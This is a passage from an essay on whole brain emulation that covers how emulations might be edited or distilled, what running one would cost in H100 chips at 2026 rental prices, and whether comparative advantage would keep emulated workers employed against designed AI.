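Drugs show that people can change how a brain works without redesigning it. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair the formation of memories. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. An engineer could imitate such effects in an emulation, for example by making every synapse with a certain receptor 5% stronger. The engineer could also confine the change to one region of the brain or undo it instantly, which no pill can do.

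An engineer could imitate a drug's effects in an emulation only if the emulation represents what the drug acts on. Some models of learning fit a curve to how synapses change in laboratory experiments. They don't represent the molecules involved, so an engineer would have nothing to adjust if they wanted to imitate a drug that acts on those molecules.

Bostrom thinks mood would be easy to change in this way. In the unregulated economy he describes, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made emulations most productive. He doesn't assume this would be happiness, since cheerful workers might be more creative but anxious ones might make fewer mistakes.

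It is less clear that changing settings could make anyone much cleverer. Stimulants help tired or distracted people concentrate, but no known drug makes an average lawyer brilliant. If a simple chemical change had large benefits and no drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Emulations might still gain something, because the need to save energy and protect living tissue limited how brains evolved. A setting that would starve or overheat a biological brain might be harmless in software.

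Engineers could look for useful settings by trial and error. They could start two copies from the same state, change one, and give both the same work, which would be a cleaner experiment than a drug trial. Hanson expects an early burst of such discoveries, followed by slow growth that may add little value. Combining the changes would be difficult because two that each help alone might do harm together, and a thousand changes can form 499,500 pairs.

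Testing for slow damage would also take a long time. According to the LessWrong memo, small chemical changes affect the rules by which brains learn much more than they affect how neurons respond from moment to moment. A change that improved a copy's work for an afternoon could distort her memory or judgement over a year, and engineers would have to run her for a subjective year to find out.

### Removing and replacing parts

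Engineers could go further and remove abilities that a job doesn't need. A reader commenting on Hanson's 2017 blog post *Can Human-Like Software Win?* suggested that a help-line worker could do without the usual reaction to insults, and a programmer without sexual desire or the wish for glory. An emulation that only searched satellite photographs for interesting details might not need speech. Each cut would also save computing power. Another reader doubted that firms would want to remove abilities such as speech, since people rely on them to work together.

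Whether emulated brains could be edited and improved depends on how far the brain divides into separate parts. In a 2016 mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that brains are highly modular, citing the fact that a few hundred electrodes and signal-processing software can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. He thought engineers could keep an emulation young by removing accumulated clutter while preserving its important memories and attitudes. Hanson replied that one example does not show that brains are more modular than ordinary software. He added that programmers try to rejuvenate old software by reorganising its code, but that this is hard and has only limited success.

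The electrode example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns the brain's output to the muscles. A designer can replace that connection without understanding how a person decides what to do with her arm. Judgement may be much harder to separate from the rest of the brain.

Evidence from brain injuries partly supports both men. In 1953, surgeons removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. He could still talk, reason and keep information in mind briefly, so these abilities did not depend on the missing tissue. But he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. If engineers made the same cut in an emulation and tested it for only a minute, they might conclude that the removed part was useless.

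Often there would be little reason to edit an emulated brain. An emulated accountant could use a spreadsheet or ask a language model for help, just as a human accountant does. Replacing the part of her brain that does arithmetic would be worthwhile only if the direct connection were much faster than using a tool, or if leaving out the old part saved enough hardware.

### Distilling a person into a smaller network

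The most drastic change would be to distil the whole emulation into a smaller network. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, engineers could record the signals entering and leaving each region and train a small network to replace it. An emulation's 86 billion neurons, each firing about once a second or more, would produce around a hundred billion signals every second. If engineers could train the smaller network only on what the emulation said and did, they would get perhaps two or three words a second, and training would take far longer.

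djbinder's LessWrong memo suggests that the first few seconds of a person's response could probably be distilled at moderate cost, because the task resembles ordinary machine learning. djbinder is much less confident about months or years. To teach a network how somebody's beliefs and memories develop, engineers would need examples of that development. They could run many copies in parallel, but each would have to live through the whole period, so even at five times human speed, ten years of experience would take two years to record. The memo adds that this might mean putting a person through years of life merely to produce training data, which raises serious moral concerns.

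Errors would also build up. A distilled copy that slightly misunderstood a conversation would remember it slightly wrongly and bring that memory to the next one. After a few seconds the difference might be too small to notice, but after a year the copy could have opinions the original would never have formed.

A firm could avoid part of the problem by keeping one full emulation that continued to learn, and distilling new copies from it every few weeks. The copies could handle jobs that last minutes or hours. But designed AI is already strongest at short, self-contained tasks, so the copies would face the most competition in the work that suited them best. They would be least suited to long, complicated jobs, where a particular person's experience is most valuable.

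### Whether designed AI is easier to edit

Not understanding emulations would be less of a disadvantage if nobody understood designed AI either. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay from the earlier years of deep learning, argues that both brains and deep networks get most of their abilities from simple, general learning rules. If that is right, both are hard to understand for much the same reason, which is that nobody wrote down the knowledge they contain.

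Researchers have made some progress with language models. In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. But their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

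Permanently changing the information stored in a model is also difficult. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, another paper from 2025, tested methods for altering single facts. Under realistic conditions, the methods succeeded about 38% of the time, compared with about 97% in earlier tests, which had given the models hints about the right answer. They failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. A firm could not rely on such tools to make a general model good at tax law by editing one fact at a time.

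Neuroscientists can do only a limited version of this in a living brain. In a 2013 experiment at MIT, researchers labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse explored one box. They later reactivated those neurons with light while giving the mouse shocks in a different box. When they returned it to the first box, it froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened there. This false memory was very simple, and the researchers had to alter the mouse's brain beforehand to create it. Nobody can yet find and change something as complex as a person's knowledge of contract law.

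Emulation would narrow this gap. Engineers could read and change the state of any neuron, and restore the original if the result was bad. They could also try the methods that Anthropic's team used on a language model. But they would have much more to search, since a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, 170 times the number of adjustable values in a trillion-parameter model. Methods designed for artificial networks also might not suit neurons, whose timing and chemistry matter.

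Designed AI has a bigger advantage, which is that engineers can train a new model instead of editing the old one. They don't understand most of what a trained model has learned, but they know how they made it. They can change its size, its training data or the way they reward it, then train another and see whether it works better. An emulation's maker can't do the same, because the original person grew from genes and decades of experience, and nobody can run that process again with a few improvements. If researchers learned enough to grow better brains in software from the start, they would have built the brain-like designed AI that Bostrom warned about.

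### Improving a mind until little of it is human

If engineers overcame these difficulties and could replace almost any part of an emulation, their success might defeat the purpose. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) imagines uploaded humans and AIs sharing a computer network and selling their work to pay for memory and computing time. Moravec, a roboticist, thought the humans would do badly. He compared an uploaded person to somebody in a deep-sea diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. To work with a set of accounts, she would need software to turn it into something like coins on a table, and her mind would then have to turn the coins back into abstract amounts.

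Moravec expected an emulated person to begin by replacing her simulated body and the parts of her mind that interpret the senses with simpler programs. These would give her roughly the same experience but represent only the details she noticed. She would need some such substitute because people deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate. She would still be slower than the AIs, so she might buy programs from them to replace some of her innermost mental processes. If she continued, she would end up with a mind that "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Moravec thought a few people might avoid this by selling human-flavoured art.

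Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, reached a similar result through specialisation. He supposed that scientists learn to isolate an upload's mental abilities as modules and connect them to modules from other uploads. Modules that follow a common standard work with more partners, so firms have a reason to standardise. An upload could then hire one company to do its arithmetic and another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually it might pay a third to make its personal decisions. Bostrom compared uploads that preferred to do these things themselves to people who grow their own vegetables.

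He repeated the argument ten years later in *Superintelligence* and added that, even if the economy began with conscious emulations, competition could produce machines that resemble brains less and less and might not be conscious at all.

Both arguments work only if the replaced parts fit together, as Bostrom recognises. He thinks that if a mathematics module had to suit a particular language module, and both had to suit the part that makes decisions, outsourcing might be almost unworkable and human-like minds could remain the most efficient arrangement. This is quite close to Hanson's view that brain code is well integrated but not very modular. But Bostrom argues that nobody has a good reason to be confident that human-like minds would remain the most efficient, since they may be efficient only within the limits of biology. That is fair, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to predict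 that unaltered minds would lose.

Lightly edited emulations could also take some time to lose out to heavily edited ones. Bostrom's 2004 paper distinguishes minds that die out from minds that survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose the two groups start with equal wealth, and the lightly edited emulations' wealth doubles nine times while the heavily edited emulations' wealth doubles ten times. The lightly edited emulations would be 512 times richer than before, but their share of the combined wealth would have fallen from a half to a third. After ninety doublings for them and a hundred for the heavily edited emulations, their share would be about 0.1%.

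### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks people are too quick to assume that human-like software must lose to other software. They tell him other software could avoid human biases, remember more reliably, and be easier to understand and modify. He replies that every such complaint he has seen about human-like software seems to apply just as well to the artificial software people already use.

This answers some of the complaints well, since old government systems are hard to modify, and language models are hard to understand and pick up human biases from their training data. But it doesn't answer others well. An ordinary database stores a million bank balances perfectly, which no human-like mind can do without help.

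In August 2017 Hanson ran two informal polls on Twitter. Only about a quarter of respondents expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds that people write now. Most thought entirely new kinds of software would appear. He concluded that they had no specific reason to bet against human minds and simply believed that innovation would eventually change everything. He added that any new kind of software would begin at a disadvantage, because nobody would yet have invested much in it or built other systems to suit it.

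Language models have made that disadvantage look smaller. Within a few years they attracted enormous investment and came into use in existing offices. Hanson might say that they aren't a new kind of software, since his post groups programs that people train with those they write. Even so, they show that a head start in investment can disappear quickly.

Hanson also argues that all software changes as it competes. Today's artificial software will have descendants that its programmers would barely recognise too, and he thinks human-like software is at least as likely to have winning descendants. He may well be right, but his claim is about lineages of software, and the question here is whether emulated people could earn a living. If the most successful descendant of an emulated lawyer had kept almost nothing of her brain, Hanson could say that human-like software had won, and Moravec could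 call the same result the end of the human mind.

### What would still count as an emulation

Whether an edited emulation still counts as an emulation depends on how much of the brain's inner workings it still copies. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation will develop separately from the original person through its own experiences, so learning a new job doesn't stop it from being an emulation. Adjusting its mood shouldn't either, just as a person who takes an antidepressant is still human.

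An emulation with replaced parts is harder to classify. Most people would probably accept one with an artificial visual system, as they accept a person with artificial hearing. A network distilled region by region might still count as a rough emulation, because it would keep the brain's main parts and the connections between them. A network trained only on the person's speech would be a simulation, like the model trained on a diary.

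The most important question for competition is which parts of an edited emulation make it worth paying for. Suppose an airline's emulated duty manager now has planning and language modules bought from AI companies, but still has her own memories and her own sense of which problem to deal with first. The airline could replace these remaining parts with designed software too and see whether it handled storms any worse. If it did, the copied parts of her brain would still be worth paying for. If it didn't, the airline would already have been employing a designed AI with her memories.

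## What an emulated worker would cost to run

An airline wouldn't employ even an excellent emulated duty manager if she cost far more than her work was worth. The LessWrong memo estimates that running one emulation at about human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips used as a common unit of AI computing, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. This excludes the cost of scanning the brain and fitting the model to the scan, which an owner could spread over many copies. Nobody has tested the estimate, and an AI model drafted the detailed figures, so the steps in the calculation are worth checking.

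### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to run two models of the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The more detailed model divides each neuron into five connected compartments, each with its own ion channels (the pores that carry current across the cell's membrane). Its synapses weaken when signals arrive in quick succession and then recover. The program updates everything 10,000 times for each second of brain time.

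Updating one synapse takes about eight arithmetic operations, which gives

170 trillion synapses × 8 operations × 10,000 updates a second ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second

The neurons add about 2% to this. An H100 can do about 67 trillion such operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 of them.

Zanichelli and colleagues thought xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, might be able to run a human emulation, because they put its speed at more than 10^20 operations a second. That figure includes special circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers. According to the memo, a brain simulation can't use those circuits because its connections are too sparse and irregular. If that is right, Colossus as they described it could do only about half the arithmetic a human emulation needs.

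Moving the data is even harder. Each synapse needs about 16 bytes of memory, and reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 billion gigabytes a second. At an H100's memory speed, that would take about nine million chips. The memo assumes that careful programming could reduce this to between 400,000 and a million. Hardware trends have made the problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4.

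This model also can't form lasting memories. Adding the slower changes that let brains learn roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the computer memory needed per synapse.

### Updating synapses only when a signal arrives

Almost all of these updates are unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times a second on average, so a synapse has no new signal to process more than 99.9% of the time. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, using a formula to work out how far the synapse has recovered since the last one. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of eight, but a synapse that receives one signal a second needs only 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, an 800-fold reduction. With three signals a second, the reduction is about 270-fold.

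The simulation as a whole gains much less. A neuron's voltage changes continuously, so the program still has to update every neuron at every step. When a neuron fires, the computer must also find about 2,000 synapses scattered across its memory, many of them on other chips. The memo's estimate of the overall saving, allowing for all this, is 10 to 50 times. Storing most numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 gives a further doubling of speed.

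The memo's figure of about 5,000 chips for the arithmetic seems to count the gain from 16-bit numbers twice, and the correct figure is closer to 10,000. The mistake doesn't affect the price, because the limit is memory. An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to store it. With learning included, the synapses fill about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them would take about 44,000 chips.

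| Version of the calculation | H100s needed for arithmetic | H100s needed to hold the data |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse updated at every step, no lasting learning | 209,000 | 34,000 |
| Learning added | about 450,000 | about 60,000 |
| Synapses updated only on a signal, 16-bit numbers | about 10,000 | about 40,000 |
| Many weak synapses deleted | 10,000 or fewer | 10,000 to 20,000 |

The last row is the least certain. Most of the brain's synapses are weak, and the memo suggests that engineers could delete between half and nine-tenths of them. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after such cuts. The memo's central figure of 20,000 chips depends on them, so 40,000 is the safer estimate.

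Simpler neurons would not help much. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would still need 20,000 chips and one to three petabytes of memory. A large part of that memory has to record which neurons connect to which. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so a plain list of where every synapse leads would fill the memory of nearly 10,000 H100s, even without the strengths of the connections. Neighbouring neurons could use shorter addresses, but the total seems unlikely to fall a hundredfold while the emulation still represents each synapse.

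### How fast it could run

At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to complete each step. If 20,000 chips share the work, each one handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves nine microseconds for synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons. An owner could buy more chips so that each handled fewer neurons, but the emulation would then cost more per hour.

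The memo therefore puts the ceiling at about five times human speed, but even that looks too high. If the arithmetic needs about 10,000 chips at human speed, 20,000 chips could run the emulation only about twice as fast.

Existing simulations cost far more to run than the memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour. The Fudan University team's simulation used 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120th of normal speed, mostly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another. It also had an average of only 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than a real brain has. At $2 per chip-hour, one hour of simulated time would have cost about $3.4 million. The memo's estimate assumes better chips and much better software, and nobody has yet shown that such software works across thousands of chips.

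### Chip prices in late 2026

The memo assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. That was reasonable for a long contract when djbinder wrote it, but prices have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts actual rentals in mid-October at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53. Longer commitments can still be cheaper. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* describes a Chinese provider asking 14.58 yuan (about $2) per chip-hour for a five-year lease.

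| Price used | Per chip-hour | 10,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's assumption | $2.00 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| One-year contracts, March 2026 | $2.35 | $23,500 | $47,000 | $94,000 |
| Actual rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $27,400 | $54,800 | $109,600 |
| Advertised rates, October 2026 | $3.53 | $35,300 | $70,600 | $141,200 |

At October's prices, an emulation would cost about $27,000 to $110,000 an hour, or more at advertised rates. The chips would also be hard to rent. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. Renting 20,000 chips in one place would be closer to the four- or five-year contracts that AI companies sign.

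Newer chips with more memory might lower the cost, since memory is the limit. Nvidia's H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so about 14,000 of them could store what takes 25,000 H100s. But Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents have risen 160% since January, compared with 35% for the H100.

### Compared with a human professional

The memo compares an emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. At $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at human speed costs 200 times as much. If it can run five times as fast on the same chips, each hour of work costs 40 times as much as the professional's. At October's rental price, these multiples rise to about 270 and 55. To match the professional's cost at human speed, an emulation would have to fit on about 73 H100s.

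This gap could close before anyone builds an emulation, which might then cost no more than a human professional. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the Earth Simulator, a leading supercomputer of 2004, with El Capitan, its counterpart in 2024, and find that memory grew about 540-fold. If memory per dollar improved as quickly from now on, a 270-fold fall in cost would take about 18 years. That would be in the mid-2040s, slightly before Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. The comparison is crude, because the two machines didn't cost the same and memory has recently become more expensive. SemiAnalysis says that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier.

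### Compared with AI on the same chips

Cheaper chips would do much less to close the gap with designed AI, because designed AI runs on them too. The memo assumes that one copy of a leading model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model.

The assumed size of each copy is roughly right for 2025. According to Asimov Press, the best models late that year had about a trillion parameters (adjustable values). Storing a model that size takes about 13 H100s at one byte per parameter (1,000 gigabytes in total), or 25 at two bytes, which gives 800 to about 1,500 copies. Models may need more hardware by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis says that large models of one common type run best on racks of 72 newer chips, each considerably more powerful than an H100. The memo allows for this, suggesting that models of 2028 to 2030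 might need 100 or more chips each, which would leave about 200 copies.

But counting copies understates what the AI could do, because a single copy on a server normally answers many users at once. The chips for one emulation could probably serve thousands of users even if each copy of the AI needed 100 chips. The emulation needs more hardware mainly because a brain has far more synapses than a model has parameters, and each synapse takes around 20 bytes, compared with one or two for a parameter.

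The memo also compares prices for a single task, writing a 2,000-word document. An emulation might take several hours at $40,000 an hour, while a model does it for a few cents, so the emulation is around a million times more expensive. This comparison favors AI, since the model's document may not be as good and harder jobs use far more text. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis was processing billions of tokens (word fragments) a week through AI tools, at about $5 per million, or $5,000 per billion. Even a week of that use, at perhaps $10,000 to $25,000, would cost less than one hour of the emulation.

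There would be few emulations at these prices. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI computing equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of that computing could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it could run 20. The number of emulations that found work would depend partly on how much the chips could earn in other uses.

### How much detail a brain needs

All these figures assume a particular level of biological detail, and nobody knows whether that level is right. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis in which estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on how much of the biology the emulation had to include.

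*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives one of the low estimates. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms and scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, that anything from 10^13 to 10^17 is plausible, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 are needed.

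About 15 H100s could do 10^15 operations a second for $30 an hour at the memo's price, or $41 at October's. At either price, an emulation would easily undercut a professional who costs $200 an hour. Even 10^17 operations a second would need only about 1,500 chips. But Carlsmith assumed that the computer had all the memory it needed, and he warned that real machines would also be limited by memory. Fifteen H100s have 1,200 gigabytes, or one bit for every 18 synapses in a human brain, which is too little to represent each synapse individually. An emulation that fit in that memory would have to be a distilled network, and it is doubtful whether distillation can preserve how somebody thinks and learns over months.

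*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 operations a second and 10^15 bytes of memory as rough reference values for one brain, without claiming that a computer of that size could reproduce a mind. Here too, the memory would need far more hardware than the arithmetic, 12,500 H100s compared with about 150.

Programmers can sometimes avoid storing every connection. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all its synapses, so he had the program regenerate the wiring at every step. That worked because a program had generated the wiring originally. No short set of rules can regenerate the connections a person acquired over a lifetime, so an emulation of that person would have to store them.

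Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's performance also assumes the right software, which need not copy anybody's brain. If 10^15 operations a second are enough, designed AI could benefit too, and probably sooner.

The cost could also be much higher. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. With 500, the computation for neurons would rise a hundredfold and would alone occupy about 230,000 H100s. An event-driven program couldn't avoid this increase, because neurons need updating at every step. Both models in their report also leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust how whole regions behave.

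### Brain-like chips

Chips designed to work more like brains could reduce the cost, because they keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a neuron fires. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, put a million neurons and 256 million synapses on one chip. Intel's Hala Point, a much larger system at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 systems of that size for the neurons, but more than 1,300 for the synapses. Detailed neuron models are also hard to adapt to such hardware, because their voltages change continuously. Brain-like chips might eventually be the cheapest way to run an emulation, but storing its synapses on them is still an unsolved problem.

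### The hardware Hanson's economy needs

The chips of 2026 are very far from running emulations as cheaply and as fast as Hanson's ems. At $40,000 an hour, running one emulation at human speed for a year would cost about $350 million. Alexander's example of a retired em used an invented price of $100 a year, 3.5 million times less. Even if memory per dollar kept improving at the supercomputers' rate, which is doubtful, reaching that price would take nearly 50 years.

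Running at the typical em's 1,000 times human speed raises a separate problem, because the computer has only a tenth of a microsecond for each step. Light travels just 30 metres in that time, and a message between chips in a data centre takes about a microsecond to go out and back. Signals between distant parts of a brain take a millisecond or more to arrive, so engineers could put closely connected neurons on the same chip and send messages to other chips less often. But at this speed that millisecond shrinks to a microsecond, which would leave almost no time for computation. Updating the neurons at this speed would also need the arithmetic capacity of about 2.3 million H100s.

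Hanson's ems would therefore need a different kind of machine, one small enough for signals to cross in a fraction of a microsecond, with memory and processing built together throughout. A biological brain is already smaller than that, and its signals are slow, so no known law of physics seems to rule out such a machine. Hanson's scenario begins only after ems have become cheap, so today's prices don't refute it. But they suggest that the first emulations would be very different from his ems, and that hardware would have to improve for a long time before his ems could exist.

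### What to measure

The most useful experiment would test how much a brain model can leave out. Researchers could emulate a fly or a young zebrafish once with simple neurons and once with detailed ones, then check which version better predicted the living animal's activity and behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a possible starting point, a benchmark in which models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons from the previous ten seconds.

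In the same models, researchers could delete the weakest synapses a few at a time and store the rest less precisely until behaviour changed. Since the cost depends on memory, the results would help determine whether an emulation needs 10,000 chips or 40,000. The tests would have to include learning, because a synapse that contributes almost nothing when it is deleted might have grown stronger with practice.

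Better measurements of how often neurons fire across the whole human brain would matter less. They would change the amount of arithmetic an emulation is estimated to need by up to a factor of three, but that amount no longer determines the number of chips. They would help show how fast an emulation could run on those chips, as would a trial of an event-driven simulation on 10,000 or more chips, a scale for which nobody has published results. Engineers could run that trial with made-up wiring, years before anyone scans a human brain.

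## Whether comparative advantage would keep emulations employed

An emulation that costs far more to run than designed AI might still find paid work. Economists use comparative advantage to explain why unskilled people find jobs even when others are more capable. Some people expect it to keep humans employed alongside AI that is better at everything. It would help emulations much less, because they need the same chips as the AI.

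### A lawyer and a clerk

Suppose a lawyer can draft 4 contracts or type 40 letters in a day, while a clerk can draft 1 contract or type 20 letters. The lawyer is better at both tasks, but she gives up a tenth of a contract for each letter she types, while the clerk gives up only a twentieth. Economists call this the opportunity cost of typing a letter. The clerk's is lower, so typing is his comparative advantage.

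If a lawyer and a clerk each split ten days evenly between drafting contracts and typing letters, they produce 25 contracts and 300 letters. If the clerk only types, and the lawyer types for two and a half days and drafts for the rest, they produce 30 contracts and the same 300 letters.

The clerk's pay depends on the lawyer's alternatives. If a contract sells for $200, she earns $800 a day by drafting. She will type only if typing pays as well, so letters must sell for $20. The clerk types half as fast as she does, so he earns $400 a day. If he were a hundred times slower at both tasks than he is now, typing would still be his comparative advantage, but he would earn $4 a day.

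### Smith's case for human workers

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argued that most people might still have well-paid work even if AI became better than them at every task. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same unit could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor gives up $1,000 of value, so the human keeps the medical work even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

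This argument works only if something limits the supply of AI without limiting the supply of humans. Smith says that limit is computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use. He thinks the conclusion would hold even if AI became more abundant, because a richer society would bid up the price of AI's best uses and so raise the opportunity cost of its other uses.

Smith doesn't work out the most the doctor could charge, but it follows from his numbers. A fifth of a unit of computing power could replace her, and that fifth would earn $400 an hour in engineering, so AI becomes the better buy once she charges more than that. If a unit could do the work of 500 doctors instead of five and still earned $2,000 in engineering, her limit would be $4. Smith would have to answer that the $2,000 would rise too. Human pay therefore depends on whether the value of computing power rises as fast as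 the amount of human work it can do.

Smith also accepts that comparative advantage didn't keep horses employed once their stables and keepers became more valuable in other uses. AI and humans both need energy, and AI's owners could in theory bid up its price until people couldn't afford food. Smith doubts this, partly because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. When he reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible, and he favoured some limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

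### How low wages could fall

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do any work with a finite amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Wages in the model approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes ten units of computing power and each unit earns $5 elsewhere, the hourly wage can't stay above $50. Restrepo also points out that, contrary to a common belief, comparative advantage doesn't always make both sides specialise. When one side is very large, it does both tasks and its costs set the prices, as the lawyer's did.

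Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any automation, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. To prove this, he imagines moving a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an efficient market. Some workers could still lose, and labour's share of total income would shrink towards zero.

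Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. He uses a standard formula for output. With exponents chosen here for illustration, it is

output = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3 × *W*^0.1

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *W* is land. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to output divided by *L*. AI that can replace people in every job counts as labour. If *L* grows tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60%. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages halve.

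Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But he points out that technology can't improve forever, since growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long because workers would starve and become scarce. With AI, wages can instead fall to what it costs to run the AI. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

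The two men mainly disagree about land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if the workers in the zone need something scarce that the AI economy also uses, but he expects AI to help expand the supply. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to his paper, are less sure, since materials such as rare earths could remain scarce. They also note that he compares full automation with no automation, a comparison that doesn't show today's workers would gain. But they think the change could be slow, citing an analysis of computer vision which estimated that employing people would stay cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

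In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) says he knows of only two concrete economic forecasts of human-level AI, and in both, wages rise at first and then collapse. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's forecast, output triples over 15 years and wages rise only a little before they collapse. In *GATE*, wages rise dramatically and collapse some time after full automation, which is forecast for 2034. Both models rest on strong assumptions, but Barnett seems clearly right that comparative advantage guarantees workers a task they are relatively best at, without guaranteeing that it pays a living wage.

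### The break-even condition for an emulation

Restrepo's proof depends on human workers not needing to rent chips. An emulation that moved to a zone without AI would have to take along chips that the AI economy could otherwise use. In his model, an emulation is a form of computing power. It is one way to turn chips into work, and an efficient economy uses the way that needs the fewest chips.

Suppose a chip rents for *r* dollars an hour, and designed AI makes *a* units of some product per chip-hour. If a unit sold for more than *r*/*a*, anybody could rent chips, run the AI and make a profit, and they would keep doing so until the price fell. Competition therefore holds the price to *r*/*a* at most. An emulation that makes *e* units per chip-hour earns at most

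*e* × *r*/*a* = *r* × (*e*/*a*)

and has to pay *r*. It can cover its rent only if *e* is at least *a*. In other words, it needs an absolute advantage per chip in at least one task. A comparative advantage isn't enough.

Cheaper chips don't help an emulation compete with AI, because they reduce the price of its work by the same factor as its costs. A shortage of chips doesn't help either. It raises the most that a human who makes *h* units an hour can earn, which is *h* × *r*/*a*, and this is how Smith expects people to stay well paid. It also raises an emulation's earnings, but it raises the emulation's rent by the same factor.

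In the following example, with invented outputs, chips rent for $2 an hour and all quantities are for 1,000 chip-hours, which cost $2,000.

| Task | Designed AI's output | Price per unit | Emulation's output | Emulation's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a set of accounts | 10,000 | $0.20 | 10 | $2 |
| Managing a storm at an airport | 50 | $40 | 40 | $1,600 |

The emulation is a thousand times worse than the AI at accounts and only 20% worse at storms, so it has an enormous comparative advantage in storms, but it still loses $400. Its owner would earn more by switching it off and renting the chips to an AI company. If chip rents fell to 20 cents an hour, managing a storm would cost $4, and the emulation would earn $160 and owe $200 in rent.

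If engineers improved the emulation until it could manage 60 storms, it would earn $2,400 at first, and its owner would make copies until the price fell to about $33 per storm. Emulations would then do that task instead of designed AI, even though they would still be very bad at accounts.

Hanson's own forecast doesn't rely on comparative advantage. He expects system designers to choose whichever kind of mind is more cost-effective for each task, which is essentially the same condition. He thinks emulations will meet it in broad, tangled work, where *a* may be low, or zero if AI can't do the job acceptably at any price. In that case, an emulation would have to undercut humans. But where AI can do the job at all, the emulation would have to produce as much as the thousands of AI sessions that could run on its chips.

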